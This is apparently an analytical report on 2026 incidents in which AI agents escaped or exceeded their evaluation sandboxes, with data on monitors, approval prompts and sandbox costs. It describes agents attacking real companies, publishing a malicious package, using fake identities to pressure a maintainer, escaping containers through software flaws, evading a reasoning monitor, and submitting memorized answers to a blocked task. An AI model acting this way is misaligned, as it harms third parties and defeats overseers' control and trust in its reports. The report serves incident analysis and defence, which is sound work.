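- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model's reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
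- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was cautiously encouraged that the newest model had stopped. In a later, longer analysis, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were too willing to risk harm to finish the task.

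Anthropic gathered part of the new evidence by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs, sometimes with edited information. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment wasn't a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when it received clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

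The prompt's claim about the internet blocked nothing, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A team that tells a coding agent it is working on a test database creates the same danger if nobody has checked which database its credentials give access to.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic had withheld the agent's messages from auto mode's classifier to avoid this kind of error. The miss also complicates OpenAI's result, since reading an agent's reasoning helps much less if the agent has wrongly concluded that the action is harmless. Anthropic says that its new live blocking monitors catch these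 behaviors reliably, but it also tested these retrospectively and on very few cases.

A working network block would have prevented all of the incidents, whatever the models believed. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The missing check was simple, since someone only had to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the evaluation started.

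Anthropic's first search for these incidents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those runs, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

### Open access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had given its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. It had also disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems.

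AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by creating fake identities and using them to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions, but said that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

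AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or even tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's systems, as intended, but did not protect anyone on the internet. Similarly, if a coding agent's sandbox on a developer's laptop restricts files but leaves the network open, the developer's private keys may be safe, but the agent can still bother strangers, publish packages or attack another company's server.

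The design of the exercise also contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed its scope to solve the task, as with OpenAI's impossible tasks. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid real people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

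AISI already used finer-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and is now adding them to this kind of exercise. It will also require its staff to justify internet access each time. Open access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### Four ways a limit can fail

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped these incidents together although the failures were different. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and AISI granted access on purpose. AISI's sandbox didn't fail, because it enforced the policy AISI had chosen. The other cases involve four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

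The simplest failure is misconfiguration, where a limit that people think they have set doesn't exist, as with Anthropic's open connection. Hugging Face had a similar problem inside its own network. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters because someone had mistakenly given a shared account far more authority than it needed. An agent doesn't have to be especially capable to benefit from such an error. Testing each limit from inside the sandbox can catch many of these errors, but teams have to repeat the tests because configurations change.

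Shared services are harder to check. The designers intended the agents to use Artifactory, but it was dangerous because it could store messages for other agents and contact the internet on their behalf. JFrog confirms that OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in self-hosted Artifactory installations that could give unintended internet access, and that the company has released fixed versions. Testing OpenAI's firewall rules would not have revealed those flaws.

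The configuration may also have contributed. ToolsLib (2026) cites release notes in which JFrog says the flaws were critical in combination if an installation allowed anonymous access, a setting that is off by default and not recommended for production. OpenAI says parts of its Artifactory were readable anonymously, which suggests it had turned on the setting in some form.

The safest remedy is to treat every service an agent can reach as part of the sandbox and give it no more network access than the agent itself should have. For packages, this could mean a copy of approved packages, updated in advance, on a server that can't contact the internet while agents use it. OpenAI had accepted the risk of a live service because some tasks needed packages or web access.

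Tools that run outside the sandbox can undo its limits even without a flaw in a shared service. In some of OpenAI's training runs, agents could read web pages through WebCache, a service that fetched them under central rules. On May 26, agents used WebCache and credentials that other people had left exposed online to create repositories on Hugging Face and set up a program there that could contact other sites for them. The container still had no direct connection, but WebCache carried out requests that the container's own limits would have refused. The outside servers that provide extra tools to Codex and Claude Code can create the same kind of gap. A tool meant to fetch pages should be unable to send data or log in to accounts, and it needs its own limits on where it can connect.

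An agent can escape by exploiting a flaw in the sandbox software itself. On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container that ran Artifactory, and gained full control of the host machine. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux containers, concludes that "containers don't contain" because of such flaws. The process sandboxes on developers' laptops have the same weakness.

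On July 9, by contrast, an agent had taken control of the virtual machine around its container, but network controls outside the machine blocked its direct connection. The agent had to find a separate flaw in Artifactory to get out. This is some evidence for OpenAI's decision to require virtual machines and for keeping network controls outside the agent's reach.

The software a sandbox depends on also has to be patched repeatedly. Artifactory stood between the agents and the internet, so its security was part of the sandbox's security. After the July fixes, JFrog published an advisory for another critical flaw, an authentication bypass that could give an attacker administrator access. According to *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, the flaw affected versions before 7.161.20, including the version that fixed the July flaws, and attackers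 were reportedly already exploiting it. An organization that patched in July and didn't upgrade later would have been exposed again within weeks.

Most of these failures were failures to apply least privilege. The agents didn't all need the same credential, Artifactory didn't need to contact arbitrary sites, and the shared account at Hugging Face didn't need to control several clusters. But to apply least privilege completely, someone has to find every service, credential and tool that could give an agent a way out, and keep checking them as the system changes, while agents can try thousands of possibilities. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few successful actions were enough. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed.

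### Detecting an escape and acting on it

Failed attempts ought to make an attack easier to notice, and a monitor can limit the damage when a sandbox has a hole. Martin says the common failure in these incidents was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This fits Anthropic's case, where transcripts recorded what Claude was doing, but nobody reviewed them closely enough to notice until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The earliest incident went undetected for about seven months, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

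OpenAI's monitoring worked in June, so its main failure was different. The alert led responders to the right evaluation, where they saw agents using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. An internal team had also seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Yet when responders rebuilt Artifactory in July, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI repaired the service and let the evaluations resume with models that had learned to use it as a way out.

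To fix this, someone needed the authority to stop the run and a rule for when to use it; a better monitor would not have been enough. The responders may have found the behavior less alarming because a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce hacking, and some of its alerts will be false alarms. OpenAI is now defining who can decide to pause or end a run and which behaviors require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents.

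OpenAI failed to detect the activity between July 8 and July 19, when agents were on the internet and inside Hugging Face. The third alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took full control of the machine running Artifactory.

AISI detected its incident late but then acted quickly. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes and had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such a monitor might have caught the agents days earlier, and AISI is now introducing one.

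At Hugging Face, several security tools produced signals, but the system didn't raise their severity as it should have, according to noze's summary of the company's technical timeline. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the software connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, each of the early probes also fell below the threshold for escalation, which made them easy to dismiss individually.

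The attack also took place largely over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company says AI-assisted analysis of its security data first revealed the intrusion. It used AI again to reconstruct what the agents had done, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models for this, but their safety filters blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have one ready in advance.

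Faster paging helps most against attacks that take hours or days, as these did. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. A rule that pauses runs whenever an alert remains unexplained could also interrupt many harmless runs, because most alerts may be false, as most of auto mode's blocks probably are. Losing a few hours matters little in a test of an unreleased model. A company whose developers depend on agents all day would have more reason to raise the threshold for pausing, and would then be more likely to let a real attack continue.

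## Whether people keep the protections switched on

A developer who finds a protection disruptive can usually turn it off. People who put monitors first argue that this undermines strict prompts and sandboxes, which protect nobody once the user disables them. People who put hard limits first reply that a sandbox also spares users interruptions, because they don't have to approve actions that can't do harm.

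### How people answer approval prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. By contrast, Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work. It concludes that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them. Nearly all commands are harmless, so someone who read every prompt closely would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99%. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, since they may just prefer a different approach.

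Surveys give more direct evidence. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. However, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges.

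In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. The share who said they often did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, that last figure was still 61%. Code review can't make up for this, because an agent can read a secret or send data out without leaving a trace in the code.

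Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it isn't explained just by heavy users hearing about more problems and getting more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

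Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

### How people avoid the prompts

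As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If those are percentages of all active users, not just of those who wrote a rule, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

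A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines a drastic choice with what may be a minor one.

OpenAI saw the same habits among Codex users, including setting broad rules for Python and switching to Full Access, though it gives no percentages. Trębacz and colleagues add that the model is still trained to follow OpenAI's policy in Full Access. Users who switch to it therefore still have the model's own judgment to protect them, but they lose the limits that hold when the model judges wrongly.

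Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. These reports show that automatic approval can lead to trouble, but not how often it does, because people don't report sessions where nothing went wrong.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for often making users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they barely control. Better prompts might help. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a tool called ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said they normally click "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The ordinary prompt lets the agent use a given tool without restriction after that click, while ConLeash limits the permission to a specific boundary. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with the ordinary prompt, so they could avoid repeated prompts without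 giving the agent unlimited access. The sample is too small to show how well this would work for developers in general.

Claude Code has since given users who are tired of approving commands a less dangerous alternative to turning off all checks. According to Anthropic, prompts for shell commands in Manual mode can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which uses a monitor. The 25% figure for bypass mode dates from before auto mode became the default, so it doesn't show how many people have switched from bypass mode to auto mode.

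### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence about approval prompts comes from a coding experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured.

Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

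The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low refusal rate, since most approved the dangerous command even early on.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and the testers alone stopped 6. The remaining numbers follow from these.

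| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human reviewers and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points above the reviewers' catch rate alone and 0.6 points above the monitor's.

The testers also refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed may have looked less alarming to people too. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few commands shown to many testers could account for much of this pattern.

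This is good evidence against asking users to approve every command as a backup for a monitor, but weaker evidence against asking them a few well-chosen questions. With fewer prompts, people might read each one more carefully, or relax because they trust the monitor. In auto mode, the user normally isn't asked about a command that the classifier wrongly allows, so they can't catch the mistake. Users who want to decide on certain actions themselves, such as deployments, have to write a rule in advance that forces a prompt.

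The study also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor refused, and a reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053. Auto mode probably didn't get its lead by refusing too many commands, because it had a low false positive rate in Anthropic's March tests, but those tests used different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

### How closely testers resemble developers

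The testers risked little, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing bad could happen. Many developers say they are less careful in such conditions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

It is also unclear how well the testers understood shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes, calls them developers.

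Other differences probably made the testers more careful than developers at work. The testers knew they were being evaluated. The command they saw was also clearly dangerous, whereas many real overeager actions look like reasonable steps in the task. Developers who use an agent every day also see far more than 50 prompts. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work, but it would have to be very far off for the average user to match the monitor.

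People did much better in a study with different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time.

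These participants only had to judge permissions, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to get coding work done. The participants' prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions needed to be blocked. Developers see technical commands, nearly all of them harmless, in the middle of other work. The testers' poor result may therefore reflect how coding agents ask for approval more than people's inability to judge.

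Reducing the number of prompts didn't improve decisions in Yan's study. For a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts, though the difference could be chance. Because the participants decided on all seven, this result doesn't measure how well a monitor catches overreach.

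A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to always allow such actions, never allow them, or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

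In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue for keeping people involved because only users know what they want, so it is more reliable for them to state a limit than for a model to guess it. Yang and colleagues' work on explicit authorization supports this, since one sentence about the permitted scope removed most of the agents' mistakes. But if developers are like Yan's participants, many will postpone the decision and then approve whatever the agent proposes. Users' readiness to reject plans suggests that it may be better to ask them about limits when they review a plan than to ask for a general rule or ask about a single command.

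### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it analyze and train on their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the workspace would be a 0, deleting rows from a production database a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code a 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate unintended harm from harm that the user requested.

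Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level it tested.

Unlike the tester study, these sessions involved real projects, but users chose the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more work that can cause serious harm, and manual approval will look worse than it is.

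The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged each kind of session, or how many sessions it compared.

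A fairer test would randomly assign developers doing the same kind of work to one mode or the other. Until someone runs that test, the comparison is encouraging but can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

### What strict limits cost

A sandbox can make an agent less annoying to use. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. But a sandbox becomes a nuisance when it forbids something a task needs.

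Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost with a test setup called Boundary-Bench. It adds restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, along three axes:

- Network: agents can reach only 205 listed domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions.
- Files: everything outside the workspace and some temporary and cache folders is read-only.
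- Privileges: agents run as an ordinary user and can't become root, the administrator account with full control of the system.

The researchers tested 12 models: three versions of GPT-5.6, four Claude models, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3. Each model tried every task three times under each of three policies: no restrictions, no root access, and restrictions on all three axes. The table shows some of the results, but the averages are calculated from the full set. The last column compares the cost of running the models under the strictest policy with the cost under no restrictions.

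| Model | Success without restrictions | Success without root access | Success with all restrictions | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
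| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | +41% |

Every model completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, whose cost rose the most, to 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

Losing root access accounted for about 12 of the 14 points that models lost on average. Terminal-Bench normally gives agents root access inside a container, while an agent on a laptop usually runs under the developer's ordinary account. The further 2-point drop may therefore better indicate how much a sandbox would reduce the performance of an agent on a laptop. However, it doesn't fully separate the effect of the file and network limits from that of losing root access, because an agent without root access already can't change many system files.

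Some of the drop in success was unavoidable. The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, mostly because their instructions required the agent to write to a system folder. In another 32, the policy broke the benchmark's standard solution, but the researchers found one that worked within the limits. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on these 32 tasks and barely changed on the other 50.

Before running an agent in a sandbox, a team could estimate how much the sandbox would interfere with its work by running the project's usual build and test commands under the same policy. If those commands work, the agent will probably be able to work too. Any that fail show which exceptions the team needs to consider.

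### How agents react to a blocked action

On the 82 Boundary-Bench tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that agents stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Timeouts waste money, but a wrong solution can be worse if the user believes the agent finished the job.

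The network limits caused the most repeated attempts. Under the strictest policy, runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, and one had 171. Package installers often retry automatically, so the agents didn't choose to make all of these attempts. When the system refused a file change or a request for higher privileges, the agents didn't retry it.

More often, agents looked for another way to finish the task. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. On one task, the median cost nearly tripled while success stayed at about 84%. On the other, the cost also tripled, and success fell from 90% to 29%. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source or finding substitute data.

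One benchmark task required the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, but the policy blocked the download. In 13 runs, agents submitted the expected number anyway and passed, because the benchmark checked only the answer. Davidovich and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the number. In ordinary work, a blocked agent might also report a plausible result without having done the task.

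The restrictions may have hurt the agents' performance more in this test than they would in a well-designed product. The agents received no description of the restrictions and learned of them only through ordinary system errors. Codex, by contrast, describes the agent's file and network access in the prompt, which could prevent some attempts at blocked actions. Two of the benchmark's checks also rejected valid solutions because the agents had installed a tool in the workspace instead of a system folder.

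The choice of harness can affect task completion more than the restrictions do. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9% of the unrestricted tasks in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. That difference is about twice as large as the drop the strictest policy caused in Codex. These results come from a single benchmark, and the researchers measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how much security the restrictions provided.

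### What a monitor costs

A monitor adds a model call to many actions, which uses tokens and time. Anthropic said at launch that auto mode might slightly increase token use, cost and delay, but gave no amounts. The classifier's two-stage design helps keep the cost down. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on individual and team plans for the classifier, which removed one reason to turn it off.

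Mistaken blocks seem to add little work in ordinary sessions. At the 0.4% false positive rate from Anthropic's March tests, an agent would make about four extra attempts per 1,000 reviewed calls if it retried once after each mistaken block. Successful runs under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy used 14% more tool calls than unrestricted runs. Comparing these figures overstates the monitor's advantage, because many benchmark tasks assumed root access, while Anthropic's figure comes from its employees' normal work.

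An agent can also use a refusal from the monitor more easily than a system error, because the refusal usually comes with a reason. However, according to Anthropic, auto mode can block harmless work because the server's check timed out or a company's network gateway garbled the verdict. A local sandbox avoids these failures because it doesn't depend on a remote model.

The benefit to users is fewer interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. According to Anthropic, auto mode users on team and enterprise plans also submit about 25% more pull requests. The monitor may not explain all of that difference, because people who choose auto mode may already rely on agents more.

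Some of the longer working time may come from auto mode also encouraging Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it. This reduces interruptions, but Claude loses a chance to learn about limits the user never stated.

The companies that Anthropic presents as successful users still add their own restrictions. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through a proxy that limits their permissions. At Garner Health, which made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, the platform engineering manager doesn't let it approve messages to other people.
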